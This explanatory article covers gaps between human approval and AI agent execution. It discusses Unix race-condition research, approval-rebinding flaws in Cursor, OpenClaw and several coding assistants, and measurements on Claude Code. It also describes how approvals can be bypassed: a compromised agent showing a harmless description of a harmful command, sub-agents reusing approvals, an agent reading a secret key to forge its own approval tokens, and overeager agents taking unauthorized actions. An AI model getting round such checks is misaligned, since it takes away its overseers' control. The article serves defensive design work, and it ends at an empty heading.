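# Time-of-check-to-time-of-use gaps between human approval and AI agent execution

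## What a human approves and what can change before it runs

A time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw occurs when a program checks that something is acceptable, then acts on it later as though it could not have changed in between. Researchers described the pattern in operating systems in the 1970s. It has since appeared in AI agents, between the time a person approves an action and the time software carries it out.

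Here, an AI agent is a language model with access to tools. The model writes a tool call, a structured request to run a named function or command with given arguments. The harness, the software around the model, carries out the call. Many harnesses stop before a risky call and ask a person whether to run it. An approval is that person's recorded decision that a particular proposed action may run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists 15 production systems with some form of approval. It is the only kind of control in that survey that pauses an agent for a human decision.

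### One command, from proposal to execution

Suppose an agent needs to change the layout of a database and proposes to run `python migrate.py --env staging`, where staging is a rehearsal copy of the live system. The harness checks the command against its rules, finds none that decides whether to allow it, and shows the text to a developer. The request may sit on her screen for an hour before she reads it, perhaps opens the script, and clicks approve. The harness then runs the command at once or queues it behind other work. When the command runs, a shell (the program that interprets typed commands) looks for a program named python, which opens a file named migrate.py and runs whatever code the file contains at that point.

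The time of check is when someone examines a thing and judges it acceptable, and the time of use is when something later acts on it. The approval gap is the time between the developer's click and the start of the script, during which the action she approved can change meaning. Her own check may come even earlier than the click. If she read migrate.py before she clicked, she will also miss any edit made between the reading and the click.

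The 31 characters on her screen settle rather little. What the command does also depends on:

- the contents of migrate.py at the moment Python opens it;
- the other files that the script imports or reads, such as a shared database module or a settings file;
- the working directory, because migrate.py is a relative name and another folder may hold another file of that name;
- environment variables, the named settings that a process inherits from its surroundings, one of which may hold the address that "staging" stands for;
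- the program that the name python resolves to, which the shell finds by searching a list of folders (the PATH) in order;
- anything the script downloads as it runs, such as a package or a remote script;
- the state of the target: which tables the staging database holds, and whether somebody has already run the migration.

*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) uses E(c, σ) to denote the effects of a call c in an environment with state σ. Effects are what the call does to files, accounts or other systems. The state σ includes the PATH, the repository's configuration and its hooks, which are programs that run automatically on certain events. An approval that records only the text of the command fixes c, but σ can still change before the call runs.

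Some commands also start other commands that don't appear in their text. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Approval Laundering*, followed one such case in a fixed version of Vite, a tool for building websites. An agent was asked to install the project's dependencies, and the approval record identified the install command exactly. The package manager then ran a script that the project had attached to installation, and the run wrote files into the workspace. The documentation of npm, Cargo, Docker, Git and VS Code describes similar ways for one command to trigger others. Across 111 pairs of approval record and execution trace, Zhang and colleagues found 40 in which the record's explicit fields omitted at least one kind of effect that occurred. The number fell to 17 after counting what could be known from general knowledge of such commands, and to 13 after also counting project files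 that could be inspected before the decision, so most of the omissions were foreseeable before approval. The pairs come from a benchmark of workflows that expand in this way, so 40 in 111 should not be read as an estimate of how often such omissions occur in everyday use.

Even commands that look harmless can need approval. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a set of rules for harness designers, lets a version-control status command run without approval only if no option redirects its folder or configuration and nothing else on the command line changes the directory. It also warns about command names held in variables and wrappers that execute their own arguments, because both run more than the command text shows.

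Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, measured how often the surrounding files change while the approved file stays the same. For each of 20 public repositories, Hossen chose a file that a reviewer might plausibly approve, such as a deployment workflow, and traced the other files in the repository that determine what the run does. Of 5,251 commits (saved versions of a project), 542 changed at least one file in the traced set, and 296 of those (54.6%) left the approved file untouched. All of these changes were ordinary development. The percentage is rough because one repository supplied 130 of the 296 commits, and without it the share drops to 43.6%. Hossen also picked repositories whose workflows depend on other files, and counted changes over long stretches of project history, whether or not an approval was pending. The result therefore doesn't show how often a change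 occurs between approval and execution. It does suggest that, in projects of this kind, a record tied to one file would miss roughly half of the changes that affect the run.

### Names and objects

*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) is the early treatment of the underlying problem, which it traces to two research projects that reported in 1976 and 1978. Its standard example is a Unix program that runs with an administrator's powers and has to save data to a file for an ordinary user. The program first checks whether the user may write to the file with a given name and, if so, opens the file with that name. The operating system looks up the name separately for each step. If the name comes to refer to a different file between the two steps, the program opens that file without having checked the user's access to it.

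Bishop and Dilger call this a binding flaw because the program wrongly relies on a name staying bound to one object. They contrast two ways of referring to a file in Unix. The system looks up a path name from the top of the file tree each time a program uses it. A file descriptor, which the system issues when a program opens a file, refers directly to the object, so no other process can redirect it. A program avoids the binding flaw if it opens the file once and uses the descriptor for both checking and writing.

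The flaw is exploitable only if there is an interval between a step that establishes an assumption and a later step that relies on it, and someone untrusted can make the assumption false during that interval. They can do so by pointing a name at a different object or by altering the object it already refers to. Altering a file's contents is enough if the program reads the file, but hardly matters if the program overwrites it.

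Python reads migrate.py when the command runs, so editing the script in place changes what runs even though its name still refers to the same file. A file descriptor would not prevent this, because it fixes which file is used but not what the file contains. With agents, as in Unix, checking a name does not fix the object it refers to. A developer who approves `python migrate.py --env staging` has approved three names (a program, a script and an environment), and what each one refers to can change before the command runs.

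Wei and Pu, in *File-based Race Condition Attacks on Multiprocessors Are Practical Threat*, note that time-of-check-to-time-of-use attacks had been known for 30 years but were considered low risk, since success depended on two processes interleaving by luck. Against the text editor vi, with files under a megabyte, only a low single-digit percentage of attacks succeeded. Wei and Pu then showed that multiprocessor machines reduce that uncertainty. When a person comes between the check and the use, success hardly depends on luck.

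### What a sound approval requires

An approval is sound if the action that runs is materially the same as the one the person approved, and if the approval is still valid when the action runs. Either condition can fail while the other holds.

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) requires sameness as a rule, so that a person's consent to one action cannot be used to execute another. Weng's example is close to the migration. The command string `python3 deploy.py` doesn't give enough information to judge the action, so the checking software has to open the script and analyse its body. The word "materially" leaves room for judgement, since a corrected typo in a comment should not void an approval but a new database address should. Somebody has to draw that line in advance, which Wang does with an explicit written policy for each scenario rather than a guess at what an operator had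 in mind.

An approval can become invalid even if the action stays the same. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, describe an AI agent that handles insurance claims and needs a senior reviewer only for payouts of $5,000 or more. It approves a $4,800 claim on its own, but while the payment is pending, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The approval is no longer valid, though nobody has tampered with the payment. The approver here is software acting within a delegated limit, but a human's approval can lapse in the same way. The researchers' design withdraws permission to proceed when a relevant detail of the case changes, and doesn't restore it if the old value returns. They tested it on 42 scripted cases, 15 of which contained an approval that later events invalidated. It held 14 of those actions before dispatch and compensated for the other,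 which had already taken effect. The comparison system was built never to recheck anything, so the test illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show whether it beats other designs.

*Loop Engineering* (2026), which deals with coding agents, writes the two halves as one formula. For an approval record r and the current state of the work G:

valid(r, G) ⇔ trusted(r.actor) ∧ r.target = target(G) ∧ r.version = H(G) ∧ allowed(r.action, r.scope) ∧ ¬r.consumed ∧ fresh(r, G)

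An approval is valid when the approver is entitled to give it, the target is the one on record, the recorded version matches the current version H(G), the action is within the approval's scope, and the approval is unused and not stale. A new version voids the approval even if the branch name and surrounding conversation look the same. An approval for a test environment does not authorize actions in production.

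A misleading approval dialog is a related problem that needs a different remedy. In many coding agents, the dialog shows the agent's own summary of the action. Weng discusses an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop, in which a compromised agent shows a harmless description of a harmful command. Ensuring that the command that runs matches the one recorded at approval does not help a person who never saw the real command. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a design for web browser agents, uses one component to make the description true at the time of check and another to keep it true at the time of use.

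The other related problem is a person who understands a harmful action and approves it anyway. *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) excludes this case and assumes a benign principal, meaning the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The paper covers any divergence between what a principal means to authorize and what an agent does, including divergence caused by vague instructions. The approval gap is narrower because it begins only once someone has approved a specific action.

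### Why agents widen the gap

Agents are slow compared with system calls, even when they don't have to wait for a person. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) reports that, across ten tasks, a desktop agent took a mean of 6.51 seconds to get from the screenshot it worked from to the click or keystroke that followed. Waiting for a person to notice a request, read it and decide can easily add minutes or hours. Some approvals have no natural end. A standing grant, such as "always allow this command", approves a class of future actions. Hossen points out that a grant that matches only the text of a command isn't tied to any file, so editing a file never ends it.

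Agents can also keep working while a request waits for approval. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) recommends this so that one risky operation does not stall a whole session. The system saves the pending call with its parameters, the agent turns to other tasks, and the saved call resumes after approval. Saving the call keeps its parameters from changing, but it does not protect the contents of migrate.py, which the agent may well edit during another task.

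When several agents share a workspace, there are more ways for an approved action to change before it runs. One agent may be waiting for approval of the migration while another cleans up the database module that the migration imports. Handoffs add another difficulty. Wu and colleagues describe a traveller who authorizes an economy flight under $250. A planning agent keeps the departure time right, a ranking agent finds an economy ticket at $235, and a booking service adds $28 in taxes and fees. The final charge of $263 exceeds the traveller's limit, although none of the software detected an error in its own step.

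The effect of an approved action can change before it runs even without an attacker. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which defines the flaw for successive steps of an agent's work, attributes it to the assumption that the environment stays unchanged between actions, and colleagues routinely make changes that break that assumption. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls it "stale consent" when the same approved call commits a different effect, for instance because a mailing list has gained members or a database query now matches more rows. In four controlled test domains, with 1,377 valid proposals from real language models, approval of the call or its arguments let an unsafe broadened effect through in 7.8% of cases. The rate depends on the design of the tools. Interfaces that accept a changeable reference, such as the name of a list, produced many more openings for this than those that require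 concrete values.

Ordinary changes also weaken a test that worked for Bishop and Dilger, who could clear a program if no untrusted user was able to modify the files concerned. In a shared repository, the people and agents who edit the database module are authorized to do so, so checking file permissions won't reveal a problem.

There is still little research on this problem in AI agents. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorted 39 papers on execution security for coding agents and found two devoted to gaps between check and use. Rashidi also points to a since-patched flaw in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that allowed versions before 1.0.111 to run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the trust dialog.

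### The vocabulary of repair

Most repairs combine a few parts. A digest is a short, fixed-length hash that changes if the data changes. If the harness stores a digest of migrate.py with the approval and computes it again before the run, it will detect an edit. A digest depends on exact bytes, though, so the same action can produce different digests if its fields are reordered or a path is written out in full. A canonical form is one agreed way of writing an action, so that equal actions always give equal digests. The record that goes into the digest may be an action manifest, which lists the tool, arguments, inputs, target and context that the approval covers.

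A snapshot is a copy of the inputs, taken at approval and used at execution in place of the live originals, so later edits to the script don't affect the run. The outside world can't be copied this way, so for the staging database the harness needs a precondition, which is a statement about the current state, such as "The migration has not yet run." If the statement is no longer true, the harness refuses the action. An execution receipt links the approval to what ran and the result.

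*Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, combines most of these in a small example where a program has to publish a make-up quiz for one student. The record for approval names the course, the quiz, the student and the opening and closing times, and it includes a digest of the questions. Its preconditions are that the student has made no attempt and that the quiz is still unpublished. The approval expires after 15 minutes and can be used only once. Just before publishing, the program checks everything again, and if anything has changed, it stops and prepares a new request.

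The quiz's author can list its few inputs, but listing them is harder in a repository. Hossen audited 30 candidate lists of the files that an approved file depends on. Of these, 8 needed no changes, 12 needed correction, and 10 dropped out of the study, most because the list could not be completed. Hossen then had two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Claude Code, choose the files and compute the digest. The digest was correct in 61 of 62 records, and 59 records covered every file they should have. Two of the remaining three were for a deployment with Terraform, a tool that creates cloud infrastructure from text files, and they left out every Terraform file. Both records were well formed, and their digests were correct for the files they did list, so a harness that checked only the digest would have accepted any later change to the infrastructure.

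## Files edited after approval: Cursor and OpenClaw

### Cursor: an approval attached to a name

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Developers can give the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside programs, called servers. They list a project's servers in a configuration file. Each entry has a name, a command that starts the server on the developer's machine, and the command's arguments. Teams often keep this file in the shared repository, where anyone with write access can edit it.

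Cursor asked the developer to approve an entry the first time it came across it. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025), a report from the security company Check Point, found that Cursor then tied the approval to the entry's name alone. If someone later changed the command or its arguments, Cursor ran the new version without asking, and did so again every time the developer reopened the project. One approval therefore covered every later command under that name. *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (The Hacker News, 2025) gives the flaw a severity of 7.2 out of 10 and quotes Cursor's advisory, which confirms that an edit in a shared repository or on the developer's machine was enough to exploit it.

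Check Point reported the problem on July 16, 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on July 29. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to the configuration, even an added space, triggered the approval prompt again. The changed entry takes effect only if the developer approves it.

A comparison this strict will sometimes trigger a prompt for a change that makes no difference, and developers who see many such prompts may stop reading them. Software could instead decide which changes are harmless, but that is risky when the line being changed starts a program. The comparison also covers only the configuration. If an entry's command starts a script in the repository, someone can edit the script without changing the entry.

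### OpenClaw: the command and one file

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands on its owner's computers, had this problem with scripts. GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) describes how a script could change between approval and execution while the approved arguments stayed the same. The first fix, on March 7, 2026, recorded the contents of shell scripts and of files for a few interpreters. A review the next day found that it left out scripts for Bun and Deno, two programs that run JavaScript, and another fix on March 9 added them.

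OSV's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53* reports that the fixes still missed other script runners, such as tsx and jiti. The fixes had added runners to a list, and a command using an unlisted runner could still be approved without any record of the file. OSV's *CVE-2026-32979* (2026) lists the problem as fixed in version 2026.3.11. OpenClaw now refuses to run a command on the basis of an approval if it can't analyse the command.

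OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* documentation describes what an approval covers when a command runs on a node, a machine that carries out commands for the main OpenClaw process. The approval fixes the working directory, the exact arguments, any environment settings in the request and, where applicable, the path of the program. OpenClaw prepares this plan before asking for approval, stores it with the approval and later runs the stored plan. If the command names a script, OpenClaw also tries to record that one file, and it denies the run if the file has changed. The documentation calls this record a snapshot, but it describes OpenClaw checking the live file against the record, not running a stored copy.

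When OpenClaw can't identify exactly one local file, it denies the run. The denied forms include package scripts, code typed directly into the command line, and commands that involve several files. Some wrappers, such as npx, are allowed if they lead to a single file. For the rest, the documentation recommends using a sandbox or a separate machine, or having the operator explicitly trust the whole workflow. An unanswered request expires after 30 minutes by default, which limits how long the files can change before a decision.

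`python migrate.py` passes the test because it names one file. But if migrate.py imports config.py, which holds the staging database's address, OpenClaw's documented binding doesn't cover config.py because the command doesn't name it. A new address could then take effect without a new approval. OpenClaw acknowledges this limit in its documentation by describing the file check as "best-effort". The rule is based on how many files the command names, which may have little to do with how many the run depends on. OpenClaw would refuse the same migration if it were run as a package script but accept it as `python migrate.py`, leaving config.py unprotected.

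Standing approvals have even less protection. If the owner chooses "allow always", OpenClaw saves an entry with a pattern for the program and, optionally, one for its arguments. None of the documented fields holds a file hash, so an entry for `python3 safe.py` still applies after safe.py changes. If the owner sets OpenClaw to ask every time, it prompts even for commands that match a saved entry.

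According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-29608* (2026), a fix meant to harden approvals in OpenClaw 2026.3.1 changed the meaning of some commands by rewriting their arguments. An owner could approve a harmless command and OpenClaw could run a different local script. A harness that needs to normalise a command should do so before asking for approval, show the person the normalised form, and run it unchanged.

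### Hashing again before the run

Suppose the developer approves the migration at 10:00 and the harness runs it at 11:00. The simplest protection is for the harness to compute digests of migrate.py and config.py before showing her the request, compute them again just before the run, and refuse to run the migration if either differs. This catches any edit made during that hour and still in place at 11:00. Reading the files takes a few milliseconds, and the developer has to review a new request even if only a comment has changed.

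A short gap remains between the second digest and when Python opens the file. The gap is longer for files the script uses later. If migrate.py opens a table of customer records ten minutes into the run, the table could have changed at any point in the ten minutes since the check.

Checking more often looks like an obvious improvement. Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, examined the idea for the privileged Unix program in Bishop and Dilger's example. They proved that no sequence of such checks is secure under three assumptions:

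- the program can check access only through the name;
- no single operation both checks the file and returns a fixed reference to it;
- the attacker can win every race, which means acting between any two steps of the program.

In the proof, the attacker can make the name refer to a permitted file at every check and to one forbidden file at every other step. Each check succeeds, and all the other operations act on the same file, so the program has no inconsistency to detect. Adding checks doesn't help, because the attacker can make the same switch at each one. Dean and Hu note that the argument applies to other checks and uses that meet similar assumptions. These include a harness that hashes migrate.py by name and then lets Python open it by name.

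Dean and Hu then gave up the third assumption and proposed a defence based on probability. The program repeats the check and the opening k more times, and verifies each time that it has opened the same file. An attacker has to win 2k + 1 races. If the attacker wins each race independently with probability p, the attack succeeds with probability of about p^(2k+1), or 10^−15 for p = 0.1 and k = 7. In a Linux test where they made the races easy to win, 99,992 of 100,000 attacks succeeded with no extra rounds, 43,479 with one and 550 with five.

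A year later, *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Borisov, Johnson and colleagues, 2005), a reply with the same main title, defeated the defence at k = 7 in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 of 100 on Linux and all 100 on Solaris. The attack still had to win the same number of races, but p, the probability of winning each one, turned out to be close to 1.

For a harness, this matters mainly if a hostile process is already running on the machine. If a colleague happens to save config.py at 10:20, the second digest catches the edit. But a hostile process with write access to the project could time its change to fall after the last check, however many checks there are.

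### Opening the file once

The theorem doesn't apply if the harness avoids looking the file up by name again after the check. On Linux, the harness can open the file, hash its contents, and run it from the same file descriptor with the function fexecve. Linux man-pages' *fexecve(3)* gives checking a file's contents before running it as the function's purpose.

Someone can still change the file's contents after it is hashed. The manual leaves this to file permissions, which don't help much when colleagues and agents are allowed to edit the script. An ordinary save affects the run if the editor overwrites the file, because the descriptor then leads to the new text. Some editors instead write a new file and move it into place under the old name, so the descriptor still leads to the approved version.

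This method also requires the harness to keep the file open while approval is pending, and a restart during that time loses the descriptor. If the file is a script, the system starts an interpreter, which must then read the script through the descriptor. Closing the descriptor when a new program starts is a common precaution, but here it makes the run fail. An open descriptor for migrate.py also doesn't protect config.py, which Python looks up by name during the import.

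The same rule, to resolve a name once and keep the result, applies when an agent writes files. *GhostApproval*, published by the security company Wiz on July 8, 2026, reports a flaw in how six coding assistants handle symbolic links, which are files that redirect reads and writes to another path. Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity showed the link's name when asking for approval, then wrote to the file it pointed to, outside the project folder. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf asked only after writing, and Augment didn't ask. The dialog never showed the real destination, so the write could go to a file the developer hadn't knowingly approved even if nothing changed while they were deciding.

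Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the flaw. The Hacker News reported that Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged it but had not fixed it by publication, and that there was no sign that real attacks had used it. Anthropic told Wiz that the case was outside its threat model because the user had chosen to trust the directory at the start of the session and had then approved the edit. Anthropic later said it had shipped a warning about such links in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz's report. Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, and its article doesn't explain the discrepancy.

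Anthropic's objection is reasonable for edits inside a directory the user has trusted. These writes went outside it, and the user couldn't tell that from the prompt. Wiz recommends resolving links before the prompt and warning when the destination is outside the project. The harness should then use the destination it resolved, because a link can change while the person is deciding. OpenClaw had this problem with working directories. In version 2026.2.24, changing a link between approval and execution could affect a run, according to GitLab's *GHSA-mwcg-wfq3-4gjc* (2026).

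### Running a copy

To use a snapshot, the harness copies migrate.py and config.py to a store that the agent can't write to, shows the developer the copied text, and runs the copy once she approves. The harness has to make the copy before she reads the script, because a later copy could include changes she never saw. The agent then can't change the files that Python opens, even at the last moment. This protection fails if the agent's account can write to the store or restore its own permission to do so.

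Copying a small project takes little time or disk space, but a script that saves files in its own directory, or looks for data elsewhere in the project, may fail in its new location. If someone is editing during the copy, it may also end up with a mixture of old and new files. Taking every file from a single commit avoids that.

The larger drawback is that a snapshot leaves out good edits as well as bad ones. If config.py wrongly points "staging" at the live database and a colleague corrects it at 10:20, the harness will still run the uncorrected copy at 11:00. The developer approved that action but would no longer want it. A harness can reduce this risk by comparing the originals with the copy before the run and asking for approval again if they differ.

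A container image is a snapshot that includes the Python interpreter and installed libraries as well as the project's files. People usually refer to an image by a tag, such as "latest", but the publisher can later move that tag to a different image. If the approval names the image's digest instead, moving the tag doesn't change which image was approved.

The image doesn't include whatever the harness attaches at startup, such as environment variables, passwords and folders from the host machine. Many developers attach the live project folder so that they don't have to rebuild after every edit. The digest then fixes Python and its libraries, but migrate.py and config.py can still change. The digest also doesn't cover the contents of the database or anything the script downloads.

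This method has the most overhead of the four. Every edit needs a new build, and old images take up storage. An approver can't read an image like a script, so she has to rely on a record of the source files used to build it. A fixed image also keeps any security flaws in its libraries until someone builds a new image.

### Finding every file that matters

Each method protects only the files that a person or tool has included. Hossen's audit found that most candidate lists needed correction, and even a small migration suggests why.

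Imports are the easier part, because a tool can read migrate.py, find the line that imports config.py, and then check config.py for further imports. But Python finds a module by searching folders in order, so someone can add another config.py in an earlier folder and change what runs without editing either of the listed files. Digests of the existing files would still match. The record therefore needs to fix the search order and list what the earlier folders contain, or the run needs a folder tree that nobody can add to.

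Other files can be identified only while the script runs. The script may build a file name from its arguments, so `--env staging` makes it open a settings file for staging. It may read a list of tables from a data file. It may also generate database commands or Python code and then execute them, so part of what will run doesn't exist when the developer approves the script. A harness can freeze the generator and everything it reads, or it can generate the code first and ask the developer to approve the output. The second option gives her more to read, but she sees the code that will run.

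An alternative to reading a program is to watch it run. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018) proposed hooks that let other tools observe and optionally restrict what Python does. The design sends every code file through one function, where a tool can record the file or check it against the approval. In a message on the 2019 draft, Dower pointed out that calls to compile(), exec() and eval() don't go through that function. Programs use these calls to run code they have generated, so a tool that watches only that function will miss the generated code.

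Hooks can miss even code on disk. According to the Python project's notice for CVE-2026-2297, the loader for an older kind of compiled file (.pyc) didn't use the common function, so hooks waiting for that event never ran. A harness that built its list from those hooks would have left the files out without any error.

A recording also covers only one run. A trial run on an empty database may never reach the branch that handles existing customers, or open the files that branch needs. Making the recording also means running the code before anyone has approved it, which requires an isolated machine and test data.

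Any list may be incomplete, so the program may try to open a file that isn't on it. If the program can reach the live project, it will read the current version and carry on. If it can reach only the snapshot, the missing file will usually cause an error, and the developer can add it and approve again. But a script with a fallback may keep running. For example, if migrate.py uses a default database address when it can't find config.py, leaving config.py out of the snapshot could send the migration to the wrong database. It is safer for the harness to stop the run at the first attempt to open a file outside the snapshot.

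## The same command in a changed environment: measurements on Claude Code

Freezing migrate.py and config.py keeps the code that Python reads from changing, but hooks, search paths and settings also affect what a command does. In a working draft dated September 22, 2026, Wang tested how often these make an approved command do more than its text suggests. The tests ran on Claude Code with ordinary tasks, and nothing the agent read contained malicious instructions.

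### A commit that includes too much

In Git, a developer stages the edits she wants, and a commit then records whatever is staged. A repository can have a pre-commit hook, a program that Git runs just before each commit. In Wang's test, the hook staged every changed file.

The test repository held a source file and a file of scratch notes with an unstaged edit. Claude Code had permission to run one exact commit command, `git commit -m "wip"`. When the agent ran it, the hook also staged the notes, so the unfinished edit went into the commit. Nothing in the approved command showed that the notes would be included.

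This happened in 9 of 20 runs, or 45%, with a 95% confidence interval of 26 to 66%. In ten other runs, the agent tried a narrower command, such as one that committed only the source file, and Claude Code refused it because it didn't match the approved text. In the remaining run, the agent never tried to commit. Every commit that went through therefore included the notes, and the 45% mostly reflects how often the agent used the approved wording.

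Wang had allowed one exact command in Claude Code's settings before these runs, so the test covers a standing permission, with nobody clicking "approve" during the runs. A click would probably have made no difference, since Git runs the hook either way.

### Matching a call and limiting its effect

Wang distinguishes calls that fall outside the approval from calls that, like the commit, match it exactly but have a wider effect. A call falls outside the approval if, for example, a different agent makes it or it comes in a later session.

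In Wang's notation, an approval is a grant G. It records the person who gave it, the agent and session present at the time, the tool, and the scope, which is an exact command or a pattern. A later call c has its own agent, session, tool and arguments. D_G(c) is true if the call fits the grant. E(c, σ) is again the set of effects that the call has in environment σ, and Perm_G(c) is the set of effects that the grant permits. An approval fails if the harness runs c without asking again and

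¬D_G(c) or E(c, σ) ⊈ Perm_G(c).

In words, either the call doesn't fit the grant, or at least one of its effects is not among those permitted.

Software can compute D_G(c) by comparing recorded fields. Perm_G(c) is harder because no field lists the files that a commit may include, so Wang takes it from the study's written policy. Under this policy, a grant permits what its text names or directly produces, but not one chosen effect that happens through something the text never mentions. For the commit, the excluded effect was adding the notes.

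Developers could reasonably disagree with some of these choices. In another test, an approved test command read a file named in the project's own settings, which a careful developer could have checked first. Wang still counts the read as a failure, but someone who thinks approving a project's tests means approving whatever its test script does would not.

An agent that decides to exceed its task is a different problem. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measures this on harmless tasks and reports that Claude Code's rate of unauthorized actions rose from 0 to 17.1% when the prompt no longer stated what the user had allowed. A clearer prompt helps there, but it wouldn't have kept the notes out of the commit, because the hook added them.

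### The rates

| What happened | Type of failure | Runs | Failures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An approved test command read a file that its text didn't name | Wider effect | 20 | 20 (100%) | 84–100% |
| An approved commit included an unstaged edit | Wider effect, except in one run | 20 | 9 (45%) | 26–66% |
| An approved command name led to a different program | Wider effect | 20 | 20 (100%) | 84–100% |
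| The agent tried to use an unapproved tool for network access | Outside the approval | 19 | 0 (0%) | 0–17% |
| A sub-agent used the main agent's approval | Outside the approval | 19 | 18 (95%) | 75–99% |
| A later session used an earlier approval | Outside the approval | 20 | 20 (100%) | 84–100% |
| The description of a command left out the file it touched | Misleading description | 20 | 2 (10%) | 3–30% |

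In the network test, the agent had permission to fetch pages from one website with a web tool, and the task asked it to reach a different address through the shell. Claude Code refused in all 19 runs, so permission for one tool did not carry over to another. It did not protect against a different program running under the same name when the tool and command text stayed the same, because it checks the name before the shell finds the program.

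In one of those runs, the model carried out a read that changed a file. It then declined to use the read-only permission to change the file, writing that this would go beyond what the user had authorized.

The figure for misleading descriptions comes from an automatic check of whether the description mentioned the file. It doesn't show whether a person would have been misled.

Wang built each environment so that a particular effect would be possible, and used one version of Claude Code with one model, so these rates don't measure how often developers run into the problem. Wang also tried to repeat the work on Codex and found no approval step for individual calls in its non-interactive mode, but couldn't reach the documentation to rule out a configuration mistake.

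The runs weren't fully independent either, because all 138 loaded extra plugins and a summary of an earlier session. The confidence intervals are therefore narrower than they should be. Software scored the runs, and Wang checked small samples while able to see the software's scores. One check found a scoring error, and correcting it raised the number of failures in the first row of the table from 16 to 20.

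These weaknesses matter most for the 45% figure, which depends on what the model typed. The 20-out-of-20 results depend less on chance, because a rule that compares text accepts the same text every time. Even one such run would show that matching a command's text does not limit what the command does.

### Approvals that sub-agents and later sessions inherit

A sub-agent is an agent that the main agent starts to do part of a task. In Wang's test, the main session had permission to run one harmless script and gave that job to a sub-agent that had no permission of its own. The script ran in 18 of 19 trials.

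Wang counts this as a failure because the study's policy ties an approval to the agent that received it. Claude Code's rules are looser. According to Anthropic's documentation, built-in sub-agents inherit the parent conversation's permissions, with some extra restrictions on tools. Wang's sub-agent was custom, but the main session's permission covered it in the same way.

Anthropic also documents that Claude Code can reuse approvals across sessions. If a user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, the choice applies permanently to that command in that project folder, whereas the same choice for file edits ends with the session. Anthropic also states that Claude Code offers this option only when the prompt can show everything it would allow. The wording of the saved rule is therefore clear to the user, but, as with OpenClaw's saved entries, a matching command may later do something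 different.

Inheriting permissions carries a further risk because a sub-agent normally starts without the parent agent's conversation. Anthropic explains that it receives only the instructions the parent writes for it. If a developer approves a database command and adds, "but leave the customer table alone," the sub-agent inherits the permission automatically but receives the warning only if the parent repeats it.

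Documentation can also be wrong about what sub-agents inherit. PromptArmor's *Claude Dynamic Workflows Inaccurate Permissions Docs* describes a Claude feature whose sub-agents inherited the session's approval mode, although the documentation said they would always run in a restricted mode. Users who relied on the documentation would have given the sub-agents more freedom than they intended.

### A token over seven fields

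Wang's proposed defence attaches a token to each approval. The token is a keyed hash, which only the holder of a secret key can compute, and it covers seven fields: the person, the agent, the session, the tool, the arguments, the scope and an expiry time. Before each tool call, a checking program recomputes the hash from the call's details and refuses the call if no token matches. The program runs as a Claude Code hook, which can block a call but, according to Anthropic, can't override the harness's own deny rules.

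Wang tested the token by replaying the recorded calls from 118 runs. The runs covered every row of the table except the different-program row, which Wang added later. The token reduced failures with sub-agents from 18 to 0 and failures across sessions from 20 to 0. It also blocked the calls in three live runs of each kind.

The session test was artificial. Claude Code's saved permissions don't record a session, so Wang gave each token an invented earlier session and confirmed that the mismatch led to a refusal. Wang did not test reusing an approval from one real session in another. It is also unclear how the token would handle a legitimate handoff. None of the six live sessions finished its task after the refusal, and a check that refused every sub-agent would have scored the same.

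The token did almost nothing to prevent wider effects. The test command still read the extra file in all 20 runs, and the number of commits that included the notes fell only from 9 to 8. The token stopped that one commit because the agent had added `&& git status` after the approved command. Claude Code accepted the longer command, but the token required an exact match.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* similarly recommends that a command run without a prompt only if the harness reads every character exactly as the shell will, although the paper's own harness doesn't yet meet that standard. Strict matching would close some loopholes, but here the addition only displayed information, and the hook caused the unwanted commit.

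The token misses the other eight cases because none of its fields changed. The same agent ran the same command with the same tool in the same session, before the approval expired. The hook caused the commit to include the notes, and no field describes hooks. In one live run, the agent issued six shell commands. The token refused the five that only inspected the repository and allowed the one that committed the notes.

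Adding a digest of the hook wouldn't have helped either. Wang installed the hook before granting the permission, so the digest would have been the same at approval and at execution. The developer needed to know what the hook did before she approved the commit.

The prototype also stores its secret key in a file that the agent's user account can read. An agent with the key could create valid tokens for itself. Wang recommends protecting the key in a production version but did not test whether an agent would find it.

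### When the environment changes after approval

In everyday administration, the environment sometimes does change during the approval gap. Kubernetes is software for running applications on a group of machines, called a cluster, and administrators control it with a command-line tool, kubectl. Someone who manages both a staging cluster and a live one can set either as active, and kubectl sends commands to the active one by default.

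Suppose a developer wants to shut down the staging website while nobody is using it. At 10:00, with kubectl set to the staging cluster, she approves `kubectl scale deployment web --replicas=0`, which reduces the running copies to zero. At 10:20, in another window, she switches kubectl to the live cluster to look into an error. At 11:00 the harness runs the approved command and takes the live site offline.

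The command hasn't changed, and if the approval hasn't expired, all seven fields of Wang's token still match. But the active cluster has changed since 10:00, so a harness that recorded the cluster with the approval could detect the change and ask again. The same check works for the active cloud account or the working directory.

### Fixing the context

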